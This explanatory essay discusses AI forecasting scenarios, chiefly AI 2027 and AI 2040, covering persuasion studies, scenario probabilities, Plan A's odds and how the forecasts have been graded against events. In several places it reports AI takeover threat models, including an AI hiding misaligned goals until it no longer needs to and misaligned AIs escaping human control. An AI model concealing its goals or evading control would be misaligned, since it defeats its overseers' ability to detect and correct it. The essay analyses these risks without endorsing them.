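Members of the public appear easier to persuade. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) had 97 Americans read excerpts from three articles about catastrophic risks from AI. Their views on matters such as loss of human control shifted substantially in a single session. Another 718 people read neutral explanations of AI, and it made little or no difference whether the text described AI in human terms, as "thinking" or "deciding". *AI 2027* may therefore not owe its effect to presenting Agent-4 as a character with plans, though a few human verbs in an explanatory article are much weaker than a plot.

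In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) surveyed the audience of a talk Soares gave at Harvard about his book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They asked people before and after the talk how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly severe loss of power if companies went ahead largely unimpeded. Among the 89 people who answered both times, the median rose from the 40–60% band to the 60–80% band. The shift in the median overstates the change, since 61% of them gave the same answer both times and the mean rose by only about six percentage points. The audience had also chosen to come and hear the argument, and there was no comparison group.

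Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. None of the ten self-described experts raised theirs, and two lowered them. The newcomers also gained the most confidence in their answers, although they had spent only about an hour on the question. Ten people are too few to tell us much about experts, but Field's experts barely changed their views either. If *AI 2027* has similar effects, it probably changes the minds of readers new to the subject much more than the minds of readers who already have a view.

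A date may have less effect on its own. UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* describes a survey experiment in which Menon and Zhang varied what people read about how soon AI might transform work. The public remained "cautious but not panicked". The researchers didn't test how credible people found the forecasts, so a date from a well-known former OpenAI employee might have more effect.

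### The case for vivid stories

Supporters of detailed stories can accept all this and reply that people's initial estimates are wrong. A reader who has never thought about superintelligence may treat its probability as zero, much as the forecasters in Istanbul may have overlooked Poland. A story that raises this estimate then makes it more accurate, even if the story itself is very unlikely. Lifland thinks people who became interested in AI safety through *AI 2027* probably have a clearer picture of the danger than they would have got elsewhere.

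Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *The As-If Machine*, provide some support from research on events other than advanced AI. They built a tool that uses AI to help people write a story about how an event would affect their own lives. The event was a 14-month wait for a medical specialist after cuts to science funding in one experiment (1,007 participants) and a cyberattack on satellites in another (894 participants). For comparison, some participants read a story written by someone else, and others used the tool to write about something unrelated, such as meeting a celebrity.

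Writing about the event made the risk feel closer in both experiments, by 0.36 and 0.38 standard deviations compared with reading someone else's story. That is enough to put the average writer above about 64% of the readers. Most of the change came from people who would otherwise have felt that the issue had very little to do with them, as you would expect if writing reduces neglect. On the same comparison, support for action rose less consistently, by 0.54 standard deviations for satellite security but only 0.16 for science funding. A risk can feel close without being probable, so these results don't show that the writers' judgements became more accurate.

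The technique could make almost any event feel close. Ashkinaze and colleagues use a scenario in which gravity stops working to illustrate how to set up their tool. A vivid story therefore corrects a reader's estimate only if that estimate was too low, and the story's vividness can't establish that it was. The typical estimate in the Harvard audience was already 40–60% before the talk, while the median among AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023 was 5%. The researchers may have been too complacent, but the audience was hardly neglecting the risk.

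Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, found that people remained aware of AI's present problems after reading apocalyptic warnings. This seems to weaken a common objection to dramatic AI stories, that talk of extinction distracts people from the harms AI already causes.

A vivid story can also be about slow progress. The Centre for Future Generations wrote its Plateau scenario as a dated story too, so its readers can picture disappointment as easily as takeoff. Someone who has read only *AI 2027* has a month-by-month account of how AGI could arrive in 2027, but no comparable account of the many ways it might not.

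## Whether scenarios should carry probabilities

Readers of several AGI scenarios have to decide how seriously to take each one. Writers of scenario sets could help by saying how likely each scenario is, but they usually decline to. The Government Office for Science puts estimates of likelihood "outside the scope" of its 2026 report, arguing that calculating probabilities can't resolve the kind of uncertainty that surrounds AI.

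### The case against numbers

The office relies on a distinction between risk and uncertainty that the economist Frank Knight made famous in 1921. An insurer that covers 100,000 houses against fire faces a risk, because it can estimate from past fires how many will burn next year. When a minister asks whether AI will escape human control by 2030, there are no past cases to count, so the minister faces uncertainty.

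People give sensible odds on new events all the time, so a lack of past cases doesn't settle whether scenarios should carry probabilities. A stronger argument against them is that probabilities divide 100% among a list of possible outcomes, and under deep uncertainty that list is unreliable. The office notes that the Chinese company DeepSeek released a system in January 2025 that cost a fraction of what its Western competitors had spent, and that China has since taken the lead in models that anyone can download. A list of futures written in 2023 could easily have left this out, and its probabilities would then have been spread over the wrong futures.

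Forecasters also need some agreement about what would lead to each outcome. Two forecasters can apply different methods to the same record of AI progress, and one can predict AGI in 2027 while the other predicts 2045. Averaging the two dates doesn't help much, because someone still has to guess how much weight each method deserves.

Another difficulty is that the people who use the probabilities can change the outcome. For example, the mass unemployment in Take-Off could happen if ministers did nothing to prevent it. If the office gave Take-Off a 10% chance, ministers might read this as the chance of mass unemployment, when it could only be the chance of conditions that would lead to mass unemployment unless they acted.

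Readers also can't tell from a figure of 15% alone whether it came from a century of insurance records or a show of hands. An official who puts it into a spreadsheet to find the single best policy may then reject one that would still work well if the figure were wrong.

### Weights that nobody writes down

These objections apply to some parts of a scenario more than others. British ministers can affect how many British workers lose their jobs to AI, but they have little influence over how capable American and Chinese systems become. The office could therefore estimate the chance that AI progress slows, continues or takes off by 2030 without having to guess what its own government will do.

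New data has also changed what the office considers plausible. For the 2026 edition it rewrote all of its evidence, including METR's finding that by February 2026 AI could complete coding tasks of about 12 hours around half the time, and then updated the high and low ends of its scale for each critical uncertainty to match. So evidence seems able to inform judgements of this kind, even if it can't remove the uncertainty.

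The office had to judge likelihoods to build its scenarios, since it threw out combinations it found implausible. It also distinguishes "possible, plausible, probable and preferred futures", but doesn't say which of its five scenarios are probable. Its general findings come closer to forecasts, such as that AI systems in 2030 "will likely" work more autonomously, and that commercial and security pressures drive rapid adoption "in most futures". A claim about most futures requires counting or weighing them in some way.

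Words like these mean different things to different people. In 1951 American intelligence analysts wrote that a Soviet-backed attack on Yugoslavia was a "serious possibility" that year. Sherman Kent, one of the officials responsible, later asked the colleagues who had agreed on that wording what odds they had had in mind, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%. Two British officials who both call Take-Off plausible could disagree just as much about its odds, and they might only find out when they have to set a budget.

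Spending decisions also imply probabilities. Suppose a department can pay £10 million for a backup system that would prevent £1 billion of damage if AI-driven cyberattacks became severe. On average, the system pays for itself only if the chance of such attacks is above

$$\frac{10}{1000} = 1\%.$$

A department that judges by average costs and buys the system is acting as if the chance is higher than 1%. If a second department refuses to pay £1 million for a system that would prevent the same damage from the same attacks, it is acting as if the chance is below 0.1%. They can't both be right, but neither will notice the conflict as long as both describe the attacks as "plausible".

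Planners who dislike averages could fairly reply that the first department was just being careful, because it couldn't survive a loss of £1 billion. So we can't infer a precise probability from a purchase. But caution doesn't explain why the second department refused the cheaper system, since a careful department would have bought that too.

A probability can also be a range. A range of 5% to 30% reflects a lot of ignorance, but it is enough to conclude that the second department should have bought the system. The arguments from deep uncertainty are good reasons to give wide ranges and state the assumptions behind them, but weaker reasons to give no numbers at all, particularly for broad outcomes such as how capable AI will be by 2030.

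### The numbers that come with AI 2027

*AI 2027* comes with many probabilities, but they cover some parts of the story much better than others. The most developed ones are about dates and capabilities. For example, the team gave a 25–40% chance that a superhuman coder would exist by the end of 2027. Readers can check a claim like this against later events, and forecasters who disagree can compare their figures directly. The panel beside the text gives only single values, so a reader who sees that OpenBrain has revenue of $35 billion in late 2026 can't tell whether $20 billion would surprise the team.

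The probabilities for particular details are much patchier. Lifland has given rough figures for the AIs' goals and for human extinction. He told AXRP that he and his co-authors also disagreed about how likely the slowdown ending was to really go well, but he didn't give their probabilities. Such estimates would be most useful for events like the theft of Agent-2, because much of the plot follows from it.

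The authors gave no probability for the story as a whole. It isn't obvious what such a number would mean, because a probability always belongs to a group of possible futures, and somebody has to say which futures are in the group. With invented figures, "the chance of *AI 2027*" could be any of these:

| What has to happen | Invented chance |
|---|---|
| AI automates coding by the end of 2027 | 20% |
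| The same, and misaligned AIs are beyond human control by 2030 | 6% |
| The same, and China has stolen a model from a clear American leader | 1% |
| Every event in the text happens in the month given | Practically zero |

All four figures are consistent. The last is useless because it is true of any detailed story, but a reader would learn a great deal from the second. The team could have published a figure like the second in one sentence, as long as it also said what the figure covered.

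Authors can also compare two stories without knowing how likely either is. The endings of *AI 2027* share everything up to October 2027. If S stands for these shared events, R for the race ending and L for the slowdown ending, then

$$\frac{P(S \text{ and } R)}{P(S \text{ and } L)} = \frac{P(R \mid S)}{P(L \mid S)}.$$

The probability of the shared events cancels out when we compare the two endings. If the race ending has a 30% chance once the story reaches the fork and the slowdown ending has a 10% chance, the race ending is three times as likely, whether the events before the fork have a probability of 5% or one in a million. The team made this kind of comparison when it called the race ending more likely, although it didn't say by how much.

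A series of stories can also express uncertainty. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that the team wants its scenarios to have different default dates for superintelligence because it is unsure about the timing. It had already used 2027, so for *AI 2040* it chose 2030 as the year superintelligence would arrive if nobody slowed down. That was the median estimate of Thomas Larsen, who led the new project, while Kokotajlo expected superintelligence sooner. Readers learn more from two dates than from one, but they still can't tell how much of the probability lies after 2030.

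### Combining scenarios with forecasts

In *A Better Crystal Ball*, first published in *Foreign Affairs* in 2020, Scoblic and Tetlock (2021) proposed that organisations write plausible futures and also judge how likely they are. Scoblic studies how organisations plan for the future, and Tetlock is the psychologist whose experts gave scenarios probabilities that added up to more than 100%. They suggested that forecasters answer groups of questions about the near future, chosen so that the answers give an early sign of which scenario is coming.

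A forecasting journal reprinted the article with six commentaries, and several of the commentators doubted that the two methods could work together under deep uncertainty. In their reply, *Can We Reconcile Narrativist and Probabilistic Modes of Thinking?*, Tetlock and Scoblic (2021) described scenario planners as thinking there are too many possible futures to judge by anything but plausibility, and forecasters as turning "amorphous uncertainty into quantifiable risk". They thought it best to use both methods because each has its strengths.

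Short-term questions avoid part of the commentators' objection. Forecasters can give a probability for something that will or won't have happened by next December, rather than for the world of 2040. But someone still has to judge how much we can learn about 2040 from the outcome, and there may be no data on that.

In 2026 RAND and Metaculus, a website where people make and compare forecasts, published a more detailed method called integrated strategic forecasting. It has five steps:

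1. The project's managers settle the topic, the aims, the period to cover and who has a stake in the result.
2. Experts write scenarios in the usual way and then break them down into drivers, which are the forces behind each future, and signals, which are events that would show a driver at work. They turn the signals into resolvable questions, meaning questions that later facts can settle. They keep those with the highest value of information, which are the ones whose answers would help most with a decision.
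3. They arrange the questions on a map that connects each one to its signal and driver, and decide which matter most.
4. Forecasters answer the questions, and the team feeds both their probabilities and their reasons back into the scenarios. If a question turns out in a surprising way, or contradicts an important assumption, the team looks at the scenarios again.
5. The team briefs policymakers on the revised scenarios and repeats the process in time for the next round of planning.

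The forecasters' reasons can matter as much as their numbers. If most of them expect fast progress because of a training technique that none of the scenarios mentions, the scenario writers learn that they have left out a possibility.

### One question about a take-off

The five British scenarios fall into three groups, depending on whether AI progress slows, continues or takes off by 2030. Suppose a department would set up an emergency AI unit if the chance of a take-off reached 30%, and its experts currently put that chance at 15%.

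One driver of the Take-Off scenario is AI automating AI research. A signal would be AI completing much longer tasks without help. The team could turn this into the question "Will METR report by the end of 2027 that an AI system succeeds at least half the time on coding tasks that take a skilled person 160 hours?" The experts then estimate how likely a "yes" would be in each group of futures. The figures here are invented, and the table rounds them.

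| AI progress by 2030 | Experts' starting estimate | Chance of a "yes" in this case | If forecasters put "yes" at 50% | If the answer is yes | If the answer is no |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slows | 40% | 10% | 33% | 12% | 55% |
| Continues | 45% | 40% | 47% | 53% | 41% |
| Takes off | 15% | 80% | 20% | 35% | 5% |

The experts' own figures imply an overall chance of "yes" of

$$0.40 \times 0.10 + 0.45 \times 0.40 + 0.15 \times 0.80 = 34\%.$$

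The probability of both a "yes" and a take-off is 0.15 × 0.80 = 12%. A "yes" therefore raises the chance of a take-off to 12/34, or about 35%, while a "no" lowers it to about 5%.

The forecasters put the chance of "yes" at 50%, well above the experts' 34%. If the experts trust the forecasters and keep their other judgements, their estimate of the chance of a take-off becomes 20%, halfway between 35% and 5%. The department doesn't set up the unit yet, but it knows it should if METR reports such a result.

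The question is worth asking because one of its answers would change the decision. If the department's threshold were 50%, neither answer alone would be enough to change it. Asking whether the best AI of 2027 will beat the best AI of 2026 would also be pointless, because a "yes" is nearly certain in all three groups and would hardly change the probabilities.

The question also needs careful wording. 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a July 2026 podcast interview with Kokotajlo, reports that METR's benchmark has become too easy to measure the latest systems well. METR might therefore never publish a figure of 160 hours, even if AI could do such tasks, and the question would resolve to a misleading "no". A better version would name another test, or a panel of judges, in case the measurements stopped.

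The result also depends on the experts' estimate of the chance of a "yes" in a take-off, which nobody can check before 2030. If they had put it at 60% instead of 80%, a "yes" would raise the chance of a take-off only to 29%, just below the department's threshold. One wrong guess by the experts could therefore lead the department to the wrong decision, even if the forecasters were excellent.

Some futures may give no useful early signals. In the interview, Kokotajlo explained that a misaligned AI that understands its situation might hide its goals until it no longer has to. If so, a year without serious incidents could be about equally likely whether AI is safe or successfully hiding its goals, and a forecast of incidents wouldn't help to tell the two apart. The method should work much better for the speed of progress or the spread of downloadable models, which people can observe from outside.

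There doesn't seem to be any published evidence that integrated strategic forecasting leads to better decisions. RAND and Metaculus describe the method as exploratory. The Good Judgment Project's trial found that training in scenarios improved individual forecasts by around 10%, but it didn't test whether anyone used those forecasts to choose better policies.

### The odds of a recommendation

The AI Futures Project attached more explicit odds to *AI 2040: Plan A*, the scenario it recommends. In it, the American president proposes a slowdown deal to China in 2029, but this is only one of the choices the scenario sketches for the United States at that point.

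*What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026) reports the odds from a supplement by Lifland. These figures are second-hand, and Hamamoto, who works for a Japanese AI consultancy, used AI to help write the article. The odds that each plan happens are ranges of estimates from five of the scenario's six authors. The other two columns give Lifland's median estimates of how each plan would turn out if the United States attempted it from early 2029.

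| Plan | What the United States does | Odds that it happens | Chance of avoiding a takeover by misaligned AI | Chance of a great future |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Agrees a verified slowdown with China and makes AI research public | 3–15% | 72% | 42% |
| B | Sabotages China's AI programme and spends the extra time on safety | 8–15% | 50% | 25% |
| C+ | Slows its own companies through regulation | 8–25% | 45% | 25% |
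| C | Leaves it to the leading company to spend some of its lead on safety | 10–20% | 40% | 20% |
| D | Races at nearly full speed | 25–50% | 25% | 10% |
| S | Halts the most advanced development for at least a few years | Included in "other" | Not given | Not given |

All five authors consider Plan D the most likely. Larsen gives it 50%, Kokotajlo and Dean 30% each, Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety group Redwood Research 28%, and Lifland 25%. A range such as 3–15% therefore shows how much the authors' estimates differ, not how uncertain each author is. The upper ends of the ranges add up to 125%, so nobody could hold all of them at once.

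These odds make sense because they apply to broad kinds of policy, whereas a probability for the full text wouldn't. Plan A's 3–15% covers any verified international slowdown with fully public research, whether or not the events match the story. Multiplying it by Lifland's 42% gives a chance of roughly 1% to 6% that Plan A happens and leads to a great future. For Plan D, Lifland's own figures give 25% × 10% = 2.5%. By these estimates, a great future might be about as likely to come through the plan the authors like least as through the one they recommend, because the United States is much more likely to race.

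Readers can easily confuse the chance that a plan happens with the chance that it works. Hamamoto did so in the first version of his article, which gave 42% as the team's estimate of Plan A's chance of success. He later corrected it to say that 42% was Lifland's estimate of the chance of a great future, separate from the 3–15%. 80,000 Hours gives a higher range of 5–20%, but for "Plan A (or something like it)", which may explain the difference because it covers more futures. The podcast's summary adds that Kokotajlo sees roughly a 15% chance of total catastrophe even if Plan A happens.

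### What would make AI 2040 wrong

Plan A won't have been wrong if the United States never tries it, since it already treats that as the likely result. Kokotajlo, quoted by the blogger Zvi in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, thinks it is worth recommending what would be good even to an audience that probably won't listen. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, first thought the plan was unrealistic because too many unlikely things had to go right. He then decided that this reflected how hard the problem is, and that Plan A was the best available plan for dealing with it.

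A low chance of adoption can still count against a recommendation. If a plan has a 3% chance of happening and helps only when governments follow it exactly, campaigners might do better to push for something less ambitious. Greenblatt thinks Plan A's verification and transparency would help a lot even if governments carried out the rest badly. If he is wrong, the low odds become a much stronger reason not to campaign for the plan.

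*AI 2040* also contains predictions. Alexander, who wrote some of the text, explains in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* that America makes only good choices in the story, while everyone else behaves naturally and tries to thwart America when that serves their interests. The president's offer to China is therefore a recommendation, but China's acceptance is a prediction.

The same rule applies to Canada. In the story, China puts its new datacentres there because America could easily stop it from using them if the deal broke down. One critic quoted by Zvi couldn't imagine Canadian voters allowing this. The authors can't reply that they are only recommending that Canadians allow it, because under Alexander's rule Canadians have to act as they really would. But readers don't always know which rule applies. Richard Ngo, who criticised drafts of the plan for the team, complained that it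 was hard to tell the plan's goals from details included for realism. Larsen pointed to a supplement that separates them.

Most of these predictions depend on a decision that America may never make. If no president proposes the deal, nobody will find out whether China would have accepted, or whether the agreement would have lasted ten years. Engineers can still test some parts. Alexander says the technology for monitoring datacentres would take one or two years to get ready, and somebody could test that estimate by building it now.

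The authors can also be wrong about which plan is best. Hamamoto reports that Lifland is "very much not confident" in his exact figures but confident that Plan A is much better than Plans B to D. The other authors' estimates support him on Plan D. Their estimates of the chance of avoiding a takeover by misaligned AI range from 70% to 81% under Plan A, the slowdown, and from 10% to 55% under Plan D, the race. But all the authors chose to work on Plan A, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among outsiders would be.

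They are much less sure about Plan S. In a discussion of the announcement, one of them said that it "might even be better than Plan A". According to Hamamoto, they prefer Plan A mainly because they expect a complete halt to collapse within about a decade, after less progress on safety than Plan A would have produced. Someone who thinks such a halt could last, or that alignment is much harder than the authors believe, could accept most of their other claims and still reject the recommendation.

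Within a month of publication, Kokotajlo told Lawfare that one possible regret was having almost nothing important happen before the deal with China. He now thinks serious American regulation should come first, partly because it would make the deal more likely. This is a correction to the plan itself, since the order of events was part of the recommendation.

Plan A also rests on a forecast that, without it, superintelligence will arrive around 2030. If the United States goes on racing, people will be able to check the forecast without anyone having tried the plan. The date is only Larsen's median, so superintelligence in 2033 wouldn't refute the forecast. But Alexander writes that if AI is merely on track to produce a few impressive innovations in the 2040s, "then I'm wrong about everything and none of this really matters".

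## Checking scenarios against what happened

The story in *AI 2027* runs to 2030, but its first two years are nearly over, and people can compare its dated numbers with events. The team behind it uses this comparison to forecast. The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026) describes the method. The team writes a detailed path, waits, and sees whether events are roughly following it. If they are, the team estimates how fast and adjusts the pace of its forecast for the remaining steps to match.

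### The pace multiplier

The team measures speed with what it calls the pace multiplier, which is 1 if reality is on schedule, 2 if it is moving twice as fast as the story, and 0.5 if it is moving half as fast. As a rough example, the leading AI company in the story reaches a valuation of $500 billion in June 2025, two months after the team published. OpenAI was worth $300 billion at publication and $500 billion six months later, in October 2025. The real increase took about three times as long, which gives a pace multiplier of about a third.

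The team graded 15 numerical predictions for 2025 and went through the story's descriptions separately. Some of the results:

| Prediction | In *AI 2027* | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, in mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Annualised revenue of the leading company in late 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion (OpenAI) |
| Leading company worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 (OpenAI) |
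| Lead over other American companies in late 2025 | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |

The miss on SWE-bench Verified is larger than it looks, because the best score was already 72% when the team made its prediction. The team expected a gain of 13 points, and the actual gain was 2.5. Flaws in the benchmark explain part of the miss. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*, OpenAI audited 138 of the problems that AI systems often failed and found that at least 59% of them, about 82 of the benchmark's 500 problems, had tests that rejected correct solutions. A system that failed all of those and solved everything else would score about 84%, so the team's 85% may have been impossible for any system that hadn't seen the answers.

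The team grouped its predictions into categories, averaged the categories, and found that progress was at 58–66% of the pace in the story, depending on the method. It summarised this as roughly 65% and judged that most of the story's descriptions were on schedule.

The story's takeoff, from the full automation of coding to superintelligence, takes up 2027, so it runs from 21 to 33 months after publication. At 0.65 times the story's pace, it would run from about 32 to 51 months after publication, or from December 2027 to June 2029. The team also expects computing power and research staff to grow more slowly in future, and after allowing for this it put the takeoff between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

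### How the choices move the result

Seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, where progress was mostly on pace. If the team had given all 15 predictions equal weight, the mean would have been 75% and the median 84%.

The same grades can produce both 65% and 75%, depending on whether categories or individual predictions are averaged. As an invented example, suppose the seven computing predictions average 95% of the story's pace, and the other eight, two in each of four categories, average 57.5%. The average over all 15 predictions is 75%. The average over the five categories is 65%, because computing counts for a fifth of the total instead of nearly half.

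The team prefers to average categories because it is mainly unsure about how capable AI becomes with a given amount of computing power, and it can track capabilities directly. That is a sensible reason, and the team published both results. Still, the choice matters a lot to anyone who wants a date. These dates come from the simple division above, without the team's allowance for slower growth:

| Pace | Where it comes from | Takeoff begins | Superintelligence |
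|---|---|---|---|
| 58% | Lowest category average | April 2028 | December 2029 |
| 65% | The team's summary | December 2027 | June 2029 |
| 75% | Mean of the 15 predictions | August 2027 | December 2028 |
| 84% | Median of the 15 predictions | May 2027 | July 2028 |

The grade for coding time horizons, the length of task that AI can complete, depends on which curve METR's measurements are compared with, because the curve that the team published in April 2025 was drawn incorrectly. Measured against that curve, which the team later corrected, progress was 0.66 times as fast as expected. Measured against a typical run of the team's April 2025 model, chosen from the runs in which a superhuman coder arrives in March 2027, it was 1.04 times as fast. The second figure is the fairer grade for the model, but readers in 2025 had seen only the published curve, and someone who took it as the team's prediction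 would reasonably say that progress had fallen behind.

Even without a mistake, it's hard to say what "on pace" means for time horizons. In a run of the old model that matches the story's speed, by the end of 2026 AI can complete tasks that would take a person about three working weeks, with an 80% success rate. In a run of the team's newer model at the same speed, the tasks are about a year long. These figures differ by a factor of more than fifteen, so AI could be far ahead of schedule under one model and far behind under the other.

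Uplift, or how much faster AI makes the work of AI researchers, got the lowest grade. It is the most important item in the story because AI speeding up AI research drives the takeoff. A critic on the blog Second Thoughts pointed out that, by the team's own estimate, uplift had reached only 17% of what the team had predicted. He argued that the overall 65% came mainly from things like benchmark scores and datacentre construction.

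The AI Futures Project accepts the low grade for uplift but thinks the grading is "arguably" unfairly harsh, because much of the gap comes from a starting estimate that was too high. After *AI 2027* came out, METR published a randomised trial in which experienced programmers took longer to do their work with the AI tools of early 2025 than without them. The team then lowered its estimate of uplift in early 2025, and its new estimate for late 2025 was about the same as its original estimate for early 2025. But the starting estimate was also a claim the team made, and the error made a fast takeoff look closer.

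### The revisions of 2026

The team's forecasts moved later during 2025 and then earlier during 2026. They mostly concern the automated coder, an AI so good that a leading company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The milestone the team used earlier, the superhuman coder, was somewhat more demanding.

| Median date for the automated coder | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
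|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

News reports made the changes look odder than they were. In January 2026 the Guardian ran the headline "Leading AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity". The AI Futures Project complained that some articles, including one in the Washington Post, had compared the old most likely year, 2027, with Kokotajlo's new median. His forecast had moved later, but this comparison exaggerated the shift because his median had already moved from 2027 to 2028 by the time *AI 2027* came out.

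The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) explains the April changes. The team gave little weight to the fact that researchers at AI companies kept predicting that AI would soon automate AI research, even sooner than the team did. It also considered the grading, because the automated coder would arrive in 2028 if events moved at 65% of the story's speed.

In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead raised their estimate of the pace to 70–90% (*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). Kokotajlo took 75% as his working figure, which puts the automated coder in mid-2027, and noted that 60% would put it in early 2028. The estimate changed partly because they graded different things. They removed the benchmark predictions for mid-2025 and the computing predictions for late 2025, and began to grade uplift separately for companies' internal AI and publicly available AI. Removing the missed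 SWE-bench prediction would tend to raise the estimated pace, while removing computing predictions that had mostly come true would tend to lower it. Dropping old predictions makes sense for finding out where reality is now, but it means that the rise from 65% to 75% doesn't measure how much AI sped up.

The largest miss in August was public salience, or how much Americans think about AI. The team's chosen survey showed no increase, although AI seemed to them much more prominent than a year before, and they wondered whether they should have picked another measure. Another measure might have been better, but a forecaster who changes the measure after a miss can make almost any forecast look correct, so the miss should stay on the record even if a better measure replaces the old one.

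The team also checked the story's account of 2026. They found the early part, in which AI begins to automate coding, very accurate, but judged the middle of the year a miss. China had not, as far as they could tell, merged its AI companies into one national effort, and the leading American companies were less secure than in the story. The fictional OpenBrain can fend off criminal hackers and disgruntled employees by then, but the team thought OpenAI and Anthropic couldn't yet defend themselves against their own AI agents. The story's claim that Chinese models would trail by about six months held up better. On one index the gap was about four months, which the team thought was probably an underestimate.

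The story's revenue forecast may now be too low. The February grading listed $55 billion of annualised revenue for the leading company as a marker for 2026. The panel beside the story's text gives a lower figure of $35 billion, presumably because that is revenue for the whole year. Annualised revenue is the latest month's revenue multiplied by twelve, which is higher for a growing company. Reuters reported in August 2026, citing one source, that Anthropic's annualised revenue had passed $65 billion by the end of July. Axios reported in late September, citing unnamed sources, that OpenAI's was close to $70 billion. If these reports are right, two companies have passed a figure that the team expected only one to reach.

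The sharpest revision came in November. METR, which had sent four researchers into Anthropic for 11 weeks, estimated that the company was making AI progress about twice as fast as in the past, and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) concluded that AI was speeding up overall progress by a factor of 1.7, which they calculated puts reality five months ahead of *AI 2027*. METR's estimates give about the same factor if the causes multiply, since $2^{0.8} \approx 1.74$.

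A factor of 1.7 for overall progress is a strong claim. Suppose that half of AI progress comes from better software and half from more computing power, and that AI speeds up only the software. Software progress would then have to be 2.4 times as fast as normal, because (2.4 + 1) / 2 = 1.7. In the story, AI speeds up software research by a factor of only 1.9 at the end of 2026.

The team members who wrote the update all now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, assuming that nobody deliberately slows AI down by much. A superhuman AI researcher is one that a company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers. In August, the earliest median among them was Kokotajlo's, at the end of 2028. They extrapolated to the new date in several ways. Continuing the recent trend in research taste, the skill of choosing good experiments, gave July or September 2027. Continuing the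 uplift that Anthropic's staff reported gave mid-2028. In the runs of their August model where AI speeds up progress by a factor of 1.7 in November 2026, the median date was February 2027.

That model also failed to predict the new estimate. Under Kokotajlo's settings, the most aggressive of the three, it put the chance of so large a speed-up by November below 4%, yet one seems to have happened three months later. This could be a rare surprise or an error in the model, and the team went looking for an error. The speed-up may also be smaller than METR's central estimate, since METR wouldn't have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate. By the same arithmetic, the low end implies an AI-driven factor of only about 1.2.

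Outsiders can't easily check scenarios against what is happening inside AI companies. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, which a company co-founder said could have helped competitors. The co-founder agreed with many of METR's conclusions but said it was hard to know exactly how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Even Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR and is among the most alarmed, thought the debate urgently needed more and better concrete evidence.

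Other forecasters moved in the same direction, though not as far. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He thought many people were updating late on things the AI companies had been saying for months, and that some were now overreacting.

Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, thinks the evidence points the other way. He used data from OpenAI and Google on how their own staff use AI, and found that the tasks AI completes there are much messier and shorter than the benchmarks suggest. The length of task that AI could complete inside OpenAI with an 80% success rate grew far more slowly between June and October than *AI 2027* implied. He argues that benchmarks need tasks a computer can mark as right or wrong, and that real work seldom consists of such tasks.

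METR's estimate and Naam's could both be right. METR studied Anthropic, while Naam used little or no Anthropic data because the company hadn't published any of similar quality. METR's estimate also relies on scores from well-specified tests, a kind of evidence Naam distrusts. A company that published both its test scores and its record on real research tasks would do more to settle this than another extrapolation of either.

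### Speed along an assumed path

The pace multiplier measures how far we have come along the story's path, but it can't show that later events will follow the story. If AI reached the level the story describes for early 2027 and then got stuck for ten years, the multiplier would have looked normal until progress stopped.

Someone who expected AGI in 2045 could also have agreed with most of what the team graded for 2025, such as that AI agents would be impressive but unreliable and that revenue would grow quickly. The team called one long passage, on how companies train their models to follow a written specification, "an easy one" because it was already true when they published. Such passages make *AI 2027* look more accurate without favouring it over slower forecasts.

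The story's distinctive claims have dates that haven't arrived yet. Chinese spies steal Agent-2 in February 2027, Agent-4 turns out to be misaligned that autumn, and the committee votes in October. The one large geopolitical claim whose date has passed, that China would start a national effort, hasn't come true so far. Misalignment will be hard to check even in 2027, since an AI that hides its goals looks much like a safe one.

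In February the team guessed that even at the end of 2026 it would be hard to be highly confident about whether a takeoff would begin in 2027. In August they began forecasting dates on the assumption that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, which makes later checking harder still. If governments or companies slow development in 2027, a missed date won't show that the forecast was wrong.

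The authors also grade themselves and decide what counts. This is less of a problem because they published their spreadsheet and admitted mistakes that critics could use against them. Their grades were also stricter than at least one outsider's. *Checking in on AI-2027*, a post from autumn 2025, found that the predictions for August had essentially come true by the end of September, and described progress as about a month behind. Since only five months passed between publication and the end of August, five months of predicted progress took about six, a pace of about 83%. At that pace, the story's superintelligence would arrive more than half a year late.

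### The record of "What 2026 Looks Like"

Kokotajlo's reputation comes from an older scenario that has been tested for longer. He published "What 2026 Looks Like" in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, and described each year from 2022 to 2026. He expected chatbots to become enormously popular, with wild public excitement in 2023 and bitter arguments over whether they really understood anything. He also expected companies to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on training a single model. These predictions were unusual in 2021, and they were broadly right.

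Some of his other predictions were less accurate. He expected AI to match human experts at Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation and betrayal, in 2025, but Meta's program Cicero was already finishing among the top 10% of players in an online league in 2022. He also expected AI to make propaganda and censorship much more powerful, enough to split the internet into territories with rival versions of the truth. Second Thoughts quotes an *AI 2027* author conceding that AI propaganda "hasn't been as effective as feared". An author replied that this prediction came from the 2021 post, and that *AI 2027* didn't show such propaganda by mid-2026.

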